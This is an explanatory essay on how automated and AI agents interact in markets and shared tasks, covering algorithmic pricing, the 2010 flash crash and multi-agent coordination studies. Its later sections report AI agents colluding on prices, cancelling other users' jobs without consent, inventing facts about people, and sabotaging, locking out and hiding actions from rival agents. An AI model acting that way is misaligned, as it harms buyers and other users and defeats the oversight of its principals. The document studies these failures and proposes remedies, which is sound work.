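At this rate, a $100 book costs about $23 million after 52 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the second seller's soon followed, dropping to $134.97.

Each rule made some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither rule had an upper limit on price, which would have stopped the spiral.

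When two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multiples is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Two sellers who both used the 0.9983 rule would halve their prices in about 200 cycles. In a financial market, a self-reinforcing fall of this kind can become a crash. If the product is exactly 1, as when each seller copies the other, prices stay where they are, however high.

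### High prices as successful coordination

Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action through trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices.

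*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a simple market in which two or three sellers offer the same product to 60 simulated buyers, who buy from the cheapest seller and will pay at most 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices. In a two-seller market, each seller earns 120 per round if both charge 4, but one that cuts its price to 3 takes every buyer and earns 180. Werner's benchmark for the competitive price is 1, at which each earns 30.

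The best-performing programs learned to charge 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and to charge 1 otherwise. A rival that cuts to 3 therefore earns 180 in one round and at most 30 in the next, for a total of at most 210, which is less than the 240 it would earn by charging 4 in both rounds.

When the same sellers meet repeatedly, charging 1 and charging 4 can both be equilibria, and both sellers prefer 4. Settling on 4 is therefore coordination in the same sense as settling on the stag in a stag hunt, and a price war is a coordination failure. Buyers, however, have no part in choosing the equilibrium. The purchase is worth 240 in total to the 60 buyers, who together pay 60 at a price of 1 but the full 240 at a price of 4, which leaves them no gain. In most real markets, some people would also stop buying at the higher price, so buyers would lose more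 than sellers gained.

### People competing with pricing programs

Werner had people play this market against one another and against the best program, which no longer learned. The table shows average prices.

| Sellers | Two-seller market | Three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

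With two sellers, replacing one person with a program did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the maximum. The German petrol stations mentioned earlier fit this pattern, since margins rose only where both competitors used an algorithm.

High prices are harder to sustain with three sellers. At a price of 4, each seller earns 80 per round, or 160 over two rounds. A person who undercuts two programs earns 180 in one round and 20 in the next, when everyone charges 1, for a total of 200 over two rounds, and can then do it again. Werner estimates that 29% of people did this. Prices were lowest with two people and one program, though the difference from markets with three people was only suggestive (p = 0.07). To bring the program back to 4, both people had to charge 1 in the same round and then both raise their prices, and most pairs failed to do so.

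In practice, people also decide whether to use a program. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave 300 participants the two-seller version. One third set prices themselves, one third could hand over all their decisions to the same program for a whole game, and one third could get its recommendations and override them. The program reliably colluded with itself, but making it available to people made the market more competitive. By the fifth and last game, the average price was 3.12 without the program, about 2.7 with full delegation, and about 2.2 with recommendations.

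Under full delegation, two sellers who both used the program always charged 4. When only one used it, the other often undercut it every second round. This happened in 44 of 127 such markets, where the program's user earned an average of 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other 83. The undercutting seller also earned less than it would have by cooperating, at most 105 per round instead of 120. Participants had practised against the program and had seen figures on its past performance, so Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to outdo the rival. Fewer people chose the program in later games.

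Recommendations failed for a different reason. After a price cut, the program recommended a price of 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Participants ignored this advice 32% to 43% of the time and charged more, perhaps hoping to restore high prices. This prolonged the punishment. When the program recommended 4 again, many charged less. The program's rule worked as a protocol between two copies of the program, but people who followed only part of its advice ended up with lower prices than people who got no advice.

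### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs long training, which limits its use in real markets, but language models can start at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They could not communicate, but they saw each other's past prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both products would have charged about 1.92. When told that a lower price usually sells more, the agents still averaged 1.69. When the instructions stressed profit again instead, prices were higher and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. In a repeat with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79.

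Fish and colleagues also tested a possible cause by returning to earlier points in the games and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that such notes affect what agents do.

More sellers do not necessarily prevent high prices. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game with identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Matching supports high prices because if a seller cuts its price by 10% and its rivals immediately do the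 same, it gains no customers and receives 10% less for each sale. Banning private messages would not stop price matching, and hiding prices from sellers is difficult when buyers need to see them.

What an agent sees and how often it acts can still affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where undercutting is especially tempting. Most conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models that saw a record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Those that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show which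 difference mattered most.

High prices don't have to be stable. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes set a high price while the other learned to charge just below it and take the customers. The first would then briefly cut its price to win some back before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost the whole time, so a regulator looking only for identical or steady prices would miss the pattern.

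## Human and automated traders in one market

In the last section, sellers set prices and buyers could only accept or refuse them. On stock and futures exchanges, both sides name prices, and a trader often cannot tell whether the other side is a person or a program. Exchanges have strict rules, but these cover only how orders become trades. Traders have no common protocol for how fast to react to one another, or for who should buy when everyone else wants to sell.

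### How a double auction finds a price

Most exchanges run a continuous double auction. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and the exchange makes a trade as soon as a bid is at least as high as an ask. In the market for the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, orders at better prices trade first. Orders at the same price trade in the order they arrive (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2017), so a fast trader gets a better place in the queue.

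Suppose four buyers value a share at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers would accept no less than 3, 5, 7 and 9. At any price between 6 and 7, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so this is the equilibrium range. At 8.5, three sellers would compete for one buyer and undercut each other. At 4.5, three buyers would compete for one seller and bid the price up. The price therefore moves towards the equilibrium range even though no trader knows the others' values.

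The two equilibrium trades produce a total gain of (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. If the first buyer instead pays 8.5 to the seller whose minimum is 7, the buyers at 8 and 6 can still trade with the two cheapest sellers. That makes three trades, but the total gain falls to (10 + 8 + 6) − (7 + 3 + 5) = 9.

Traders need very little intelligence for a market to work. In 1993 Gode and Sunder showed that programs quoting random prices, but never trading at a loss, captured about as much of the possible gain as people did. *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) describes the better programs that researchers built next, including ZIP, which raises or lowers its profit margin according to recent bids, asks and trades. Markets with only ZIP programs reach the equilibrium price, as do markets with only people.

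### People and programs in the laboratory

Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, were the first to test markets with both human and automated traders. They ran six experiments at IBM, each with equal numbers of people and programs. One experiment used slow ZIP programs, which acted about every five seconds or after a trade. The other five used fast programs, which acted about every second and after every new quote. Of these five, one used ZIP and four used a rival program called MGD.

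The programs earned more than the people in all six experiments, averaging 10,381 units of profit against 7,358. Das and colleagues also compared each group's profit with what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. The programs earned 102.6% of that amount and the people 87.6%. The percentages are the fairer comparison, because the figures imply that the programs would have earned more than the people even at the equilibrium price (about 10,100 units, compared with 8,400).

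Prices also stayed far from equilibrium throughout, which had not happened in markets of only people or only programs. Even so, the averages imply that people and programs together captured roughly 96% of the possible gains. The prices therefore shifted gains from people to programs more than they reduced the total.

There were only six experiments, and just one used slow programs, so they provide little evidence on whether speed was the cause. De Luca and Dave Cliff replicated the programs' advantage a decade later, but an experiment with 746 students at Wuhan University only partly confirmed it. The Wuhan experiment's fast ZIP programs revised their orders about once a second, and its slow ones about every five seconds.

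In balanced markets, with three people and three programs on each side, traders captured over 98% of the possible gains. Fast programs earned more than people as buyers but less as sellers. Slow programs earned less than people as buyers and about the same as sellers. Fast programs also tended to trade with one another at the start of each period, which partly split the market. About 35% of trades were between a person and a program when the programs were fast, compared with 48% when they were slow and the 50% expected if traders had met at random.

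The fast programs did much worse when they made up one side of the market and people made up the other. The table shows what share of all possible gains the first group in each row earned.

| Market | People | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers facing six human buyers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Six buyers facing six human sellers | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| Six buyers facing one human seller | 18% | 17% | 2% |

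When an offer was rejected, a fast program made a better one. Its five rivals did the same, so they could concede repeatedly while the people on the other side waited. The slow programs did not react to rejected offers at all, so the comparison does not isolate speed. ZIP is also a very simple program, and a modern AI agent could presumably learn to wait. But the experiment shows that a trader can lose money by being fast, and that a program's results in a balanced market are a poor guide to how it will do when most programs like it want to sell.

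People may also behave differently when they know that programs are present. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran six sessions in each of three conditions: only people, people with trading programs they had not been told about, and people with programs they had been told about. De Luca and colleagues report that the market was more efficient when people knew about the programs. When people did not know, it was less efficient than a market with only people. Grossklags and Schmidt cautioned that results varied a lot between sessions.

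In 2018 Mike Farjam and Oliver Kirchkamp isolated the effect of expectations by varying only whether people thought that programs might be trading. Bubbles, in which an asset trades well above the value of its future payments, were clearly smaller when people expected programs. Announcing that programs may take part could therefore change a market before any program makes a trade.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

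The best-documented failure in a real mixed market took place in the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share indices that were already more than 4% below the previous day's close fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The main steps were these:

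1. **Before 2:32 p.m.:** Prices were unusually volatile, and there were fewer buy orders than usual.
2. **2:32:** A mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
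3. **The next few minutes:** High-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very often and hold little), long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts. The arbitrageurs sold shares at the same time, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
4. **2:41 to 2:44:** High-frequency traders began selling too, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.
5. **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** High-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
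6. **2:45:28:** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange, the CME, paused trading for five seconds.
7. **2:45:33:** Trading resumed. The E-mini stabilised and soon began to recover.
8. **By 3:08:** The E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

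Shares recovered later than the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of the orders behind these trades came from ordinary investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a price fell far enough.

The fund's 9% rule would normally be cautious, because high volume usually means a market can absorb a large order. But contracts traded back and forth also count as volume. When high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in step 5, the rule would have required the fund to sell about 2,400 more, although those traders had added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The rule and the fast trading could therefore reinforce each other, much like the two booksellers' pricing rules.

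Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to examine who was buying. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers, who also bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the volume on the three days before the crash, but their combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. The market makers' combined net holdings never exceeded 1,500, whereas the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

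High-frequency traders could thus pass on heavy selling but not absorb it. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further. Traders who declined to buy broke no exchange rule, because the E-mini market did not require any trader to keep offering to buy.

### What remains disputed

The fund's order, with which the official account begins, cannot explain the crash alone. The CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and that the mood of the market was evident before the fund began selling. According to the official report, the fund's program also kept selling after the collapse, while prices recovered, which suggests that the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much as the number of sales.

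Researchers also disagree about the role of high-frequency traders. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version claims only that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash, while the same relationship for market makers did. If so, high-frequency traders behaved as usual, but their usual behaviour may have been harmful when so few others were buying.

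The published paper also reviews other explanations. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order patterns hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and an exchange-traded fund holding the same shares may have broken down, which would have kept out arbitrageurs who could have bought. Nanex, a market data company, maintained that the fund selling E-minis never sent orders that demanded an immediate trade, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which demand one.

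These explanations are partly compatible, and a single event is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. There is strong evidence for the sequence of trades and the shortage of buyers at the end, but much weaker evidence on whether a smaller order or slower programs would have prevented the crash.

### Language models that make the same errors

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules that different firms had written. Traders that run on the same language model may have more in common. A market can combine the knowledge of many traders only if they make different mistakes. If N traders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

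N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent traders. With ρ = 0, ten traders are worth ten, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly LLM traders' errors were correlated on 50 yes-or-no questions. Copies of the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one model working alone (70.2%). Different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more traders would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation. That limit is about 1.5 for copies and 2.5 for different models.

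*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a financial market and found that using models from more providers did not remove the main source of correlated risk, because models from different providers shared assumptions. The paper's comparison of this risk to the 2010 crash is loose. That crash came largely from programs reacting to each other's trades, whereas traders with the same beliefs can all be wrong without reacting to one another.

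### Correlated selling in a simulation

The distinction between shared beliefs and shared reactions is central to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), which simulates AI agents that manage money for many clients. Each agent forms views about 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, applies a safety rule and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of more than 15%. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models, and the underlying share returns on data from 1990 to 2022.

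Safety rules can turn a small fall into a large one. If each 1% fall triggers sales that push prices down by a further κ%, an initial fall grows to

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ).

The fall doubles at κ = 0.5, is five times as large at 0.8, and has no limit when κ is 1 or more. This formula assumes that doubling sales doubles the fall in price. Kohli's main model instead assumes that the price moves with the square root of the excess sales, an assumption with better empirical support. Selling four times as much then only doubles the fall, so the spiral weakens as it grows.

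Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed the share index down in a five-day period bad enough to occur only 1% of the time. Their trading lowered the index by 0.62% when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. Agents that checked their portfolios continuously pushed the index down 1.5 to 1.9 times as far as agents with the same views that checked monthly on staggered dates.

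Surprisingly, the number of model providers made almost no difference to these market-wide falls. An agent that dislikes one share usually buys another, so shared opinions mostly move money around within the market. When a safety rule tells agents to hold less of everything, they all sell at once. Kohli compared several remedies, with agents holding 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the agents' share of a bad fall |
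|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | no clear change |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the agents' combined trading when it is heavy | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different safety thresholds and settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Noise did harm here, although random numbers helped the agents that shared two servers to spread out. Noise in an agent's opinions of individual shares makes the agent trade more but does not affect when its safety rule triggers a sale. At the strongest noise setting, agents replaced their whole portfolio about 11 times a year instead of about once.

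Having many providers still limits the damage if one fails. When Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days, the index fell by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market, and found that they were most dangerous when prices fell fast. They made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper, or about 2.5 points with the combined remedies, although the second figure is very uncertain. In 2008, they made the low point slightly shallower because they sold early and had begun buying again before prices reached it.

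These results come from a model, and some depend heavily on its assumptions. When Kohli made price moves proportional to sales and gave every agent a safety rule, the bad five-day fall grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. The model also represents everyone except the agents with a formula for how prices respond to trading. Real people might sell before the agents did, or they might buy when they saw the agents selling, just as people learned to take the road that AI agents avoided. The finding that varying the selling rules matters more than varying the agents' models is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in a market with people.

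### What regulators have warned about

Regulators have become more concerned over the past two years. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech about trading programs that might collude or worsen volatility (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By 12 November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

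Later that month, the committee's own assessment considered what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a related concern outside trading, that AI agents acting properly for bank customers could move deposits fast enough to accelerate a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

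All these warnings are about what could happen. The 2010 crash shows that automated traders can run out of buyers within minutes, but it didn't involve language models or copies of a single program. The evidence that similar AI agents would sell together comes from simulations and tests of their forecasts. The Bank of England is running its own simulations to study herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

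### Trading pauses

The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging evidence for trading pauses, because the E-mini was falling fast when the pause began and stabilised once it ended. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to set a single opening price. The pause gave buyers time to arrive and stopped sellers from racing one another for the few buyers left. But this is a single case, and nobody knows whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

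The pause also covered only one market, and the worst trades in individual shares happened around and after it. In response, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause across all exchanges for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). This rule would probably have prevented many of the trades at prices 60% away from normal.

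A trading pause can't prevent a fall too small to trigger it. Kohli's simulated market stopped AI agents from pushing prices down further once the index had fallen 7% in a day, but this limit hardly ever applied in the main experiments, and the agents still did damage without reaching it. Pauses can also encourage selling, because traders who see one coming have a reason to sell before they are locked in. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering a more drastic measure, "kill switches" for trading. Switching off faulty programs would stop them from selling, but if they were also the main buyers, it could leave the market with even fewer buyers.

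### Limits on orders

The fund that sold in 2010 had already limited its selling program to 9% of recent volume. The limit failed because other traders' activity raised the volume, which let the program sell more. A minimum price would have made the program wait as the market fell, but left the fund without the protection it wanted. A limit based on the number of waiting buy orders would have reacted to the shortage of buyers, but traders can cancel such orders instantly.

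Kohli's cap limits all AI agents together. Once their net trading in a day reaches 20% of normal daily volume, it holds them to 10%. This version applied on 14.6% of days. A stricter one reduced the bad falls by 59% but applied on more than half of all days, so it would regularly restrict ordinary trading. When agents also had varied safety rules and spread out their trades, the 20% version applied on only 0.7% of days. However, the model keeps normal daily volume fixed, so traders could not loosen the cap by passing contracts back and forth, as they did with the fund's limit in 2010. A real cap would need a measure of volume that traders could not inflate.

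Developers do not always build in such limits themselves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated academic designs for trading with language models and found that none included the controls that market rules require.

### Frequent batch auctions

A third remedy, proposed by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Suppose a seller is asking 100 for a share when news raises its value to 101. In continuous trading, the first program to react can buy at 100 before the seller cancels the offer. In a batch auction, several programs would notice the news within the same interval and have to outbid one another for the share, so the seller would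 get close to 101.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the three days before the 2010 crash, when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in a given second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. One would expect this if fast traders were buying from people and programs that had not yet updated their prices.

Experiments suggest that slower trading can help mixed markets too. In one that compared programs at two speeds, prices settled closer to equilibrium and traders captured more of the possible gains when the programs acted at a human pace. But in another, where the same asset traded in several markets, faster programs were better at keeping its prices consistent across them. Batching trades every tenth of a second would put fast programs on equal terms with slightly slower ones, but it would do little for people who trade by hand,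 because the interval is far too short for them to respond.

Batch auctions would not have supplied the missing buyers in 2010 either. With buy orders for about 1,000 contracts and far more for sale, an auction would also have set a very low price unless it had waited long enough for new buyers to arrive, as the auction after the five-second pause did. Batch auctions would hardly affect the selling in Kohli's model, where falls build up over days and no agent gains by acting a tenth of a second sooner.

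## Agents acting for different people

Traders on an exchange expect each other to act in their own interests, but AI agents also meet in places where people would usually settle competing claims by talking, such as a shared codebase or a clinic's calendar. Each agent has instructions from its own principal, and none of those instructions describe the best outcome for the group. An agent knows how urgent its own principal's request is but has to rely on what the other agents say about theirs. Unless someone appoints a leader, no agent has the authority to make another wait.

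Suppose three researchers share a computing budget of 100 units, and each has a job that needs 50. If their agents all start at once and draw on the budget equally, each job gets 33 units and none finishes. If one agent waits, the other two jobs finish. This is the same problem as the narrow bridge, except that an agent that gives way also seems to be failing the researcher it acts for.

Some losses in these settings come from miscoordination, where every principal could have done better. Others come from a conflict of interest, where one principal can gain only if another loses. A group's total score does not reliably distinguish the two, because it can rise when one agent cancels another user's job to make room for a more valuable one.

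### One coordinator or one agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what groups lose when each user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

- **Computing budget:** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four people's 92 jobs needed nearly three times the budget.
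- **Merge queue:** Four programmers each want a fix added to a shared codebase before a deadline, but there are only one or two machines for testing the fixes.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient, rebook them and let them know.
- **Group orders:** Up to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a special request, such as having only a side dish.

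In each setting, the researchers compared a team of one agent per user with a single coordinator serving all the users. Only some teams could exchange messages, and the table shows results for those teams.

| Setting and score | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
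| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In group orders, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Without messages, teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and teams placing group orders rarely honoured the request. But in the clinic, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models tested. With Opus 5 they did clearly better, at 81.0% compared with 69.5% on the runs that both completed. These agents could still read and write shared patient notes, which may have been more useful than messages because any agent dealing with a patient could look them up.

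The clinic also shows how much partial information can hurt a team's performance. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the GPT-5.6-sol team scored 4 percentage points below its coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, some from relatives, it scored 36 points below. But knowing the facts was often not enough. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end.

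### Stalling, overriding and invented claims

Many agents sharing the computing budget never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also lost value by spending the budget on jobs they did not finish, as in the example of the three researchers.

Other agents acted too freely. Teams of GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 teams did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 teams never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so someone who looked only at the score would mistake overruling people for better coordination.

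In group orders, agents made edits that went against the special request, such as removing the item the user had asked for, in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. They also invented facts about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models. Opus 5, one of the models tested, identified these inventions, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human judgements. They also did not establish that the edits or inventions caused the poor results.

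Timing was a simpler problem. The user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs the agent ordered before the request appeared in its working context. Agents that had the request in context honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that did not.

### What the remedies suggest about the causes

Unlike a team, a coordinator sees every request, decides alone and serves all the users equally, so its higher score does not show which of these differences matters. The remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tried are more informative.

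For the computing budget, the researchers gave the Claude teams a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Some leads controlled every job, while others could only give advice. Both kinds improved results at every team size. When told to rank jobs by value, both beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of 16. That leads helped even when they could only advise suggests that much of the loss was miscoordination, because an agent determined to put its own user first could have ignored them. However, Claude agents may be unusually willing to take advice, and the researchers did not test leads with other models.

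In the merge queue, the order in which teams added two fixes matched the fixes' relative value only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. When the researchers gave all the agents the release manager's priorities and a lead announced which fix to drop, the teams reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they had the priorities, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last fix. That instruction resolved the conflict of interest by imposing a rule under which the user whose fix came last got nothing.

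At the clinic, agents that failed to book an urgent patient often offered self-care advice, a waiting list or a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They were failing their own principals, and better communication would not have changed that. Instructions to insist on a same-day booking, to finish it before ending the call and to act on information from relatives raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators did not have these instructions.

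The researchers reran the group orders that had failed. Trying again succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, and letting only a lead place the order worked no better. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Most of the people in these groups lost little by honouring the request, so they had little conflict of interest to overcome.

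### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic studied a much sharper conflict in the research that produced the identical branch names and matching prices described earlier. Three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to convert the same program, which ran on a shared machine, into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model and watched each run for up to four hours.

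An agent that installed its own version undid the others' work. This looked the same as deliberate sabotage to the others, and agents running on every model tested soon assumed it was sabotage. They retaliated by stopping one another's programs, blocking one another's access and disguising what they were doing. They looked for stronger measures when the first ones failed, unlike Wikipedia's bots, which had undone each other's edits for years but only by repeating the same edit.

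Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: force, where one agent shut the others out; withdrawal, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed on a resolution; and runs that never settled. Mythos 5, the newest model mentioned, reached a truce in 98% of runs. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force. This fits Anthropic's statement that most runs with these two older models ended by force or never settled. If Hyrax's figures are right, dozens of these runs never settled.

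The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic counted as truces some runs in which a Mythos agent first shut the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

Agents could reach truces once they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of the runs that ended this way, they apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead agreed to compare the three versions' performance and keep the best. In one of these, the agent working in the language Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents gave up their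 tasks. The agents had agreed on a rule for choosing among the outcomes, but their interests now conflicted over which rule to use.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) notes that such a truce discards two of the three users' instructions without asking the users. If a person had chosen one language before the work began, the agents would not have fought. The commentary adds that the researchers set up the conflict deliberately and gave the agents full control of the shared machine. The 98% figure therefore does not show how often such fights happen in ordinary use, or how agents from different developers would end them.

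Both kinds of loss occurred here. The program could end up in only one language, so at least two instructions had to fail however well the agents coordinated. The hours of sabotage were avoidable, because each agent would have lost little by stopping to ask if the others had stopped too. It is less clear how much users would have lost, because there were no real users. Someone who wanted any modern version of the program might have been happy with Rust, but someone whose other software depended on Go, one of the other two languages, would not have been.

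### A marketplace with real owners

Agents acted for real people in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

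Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or by the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. An item should therefore cost about $5 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus, a large difference given that the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

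These price differences reflect a conflict of interest. The bicycle sold either way, and the buyer gained whatever its owner lost by having the weaker agent. People did not seem to notice. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

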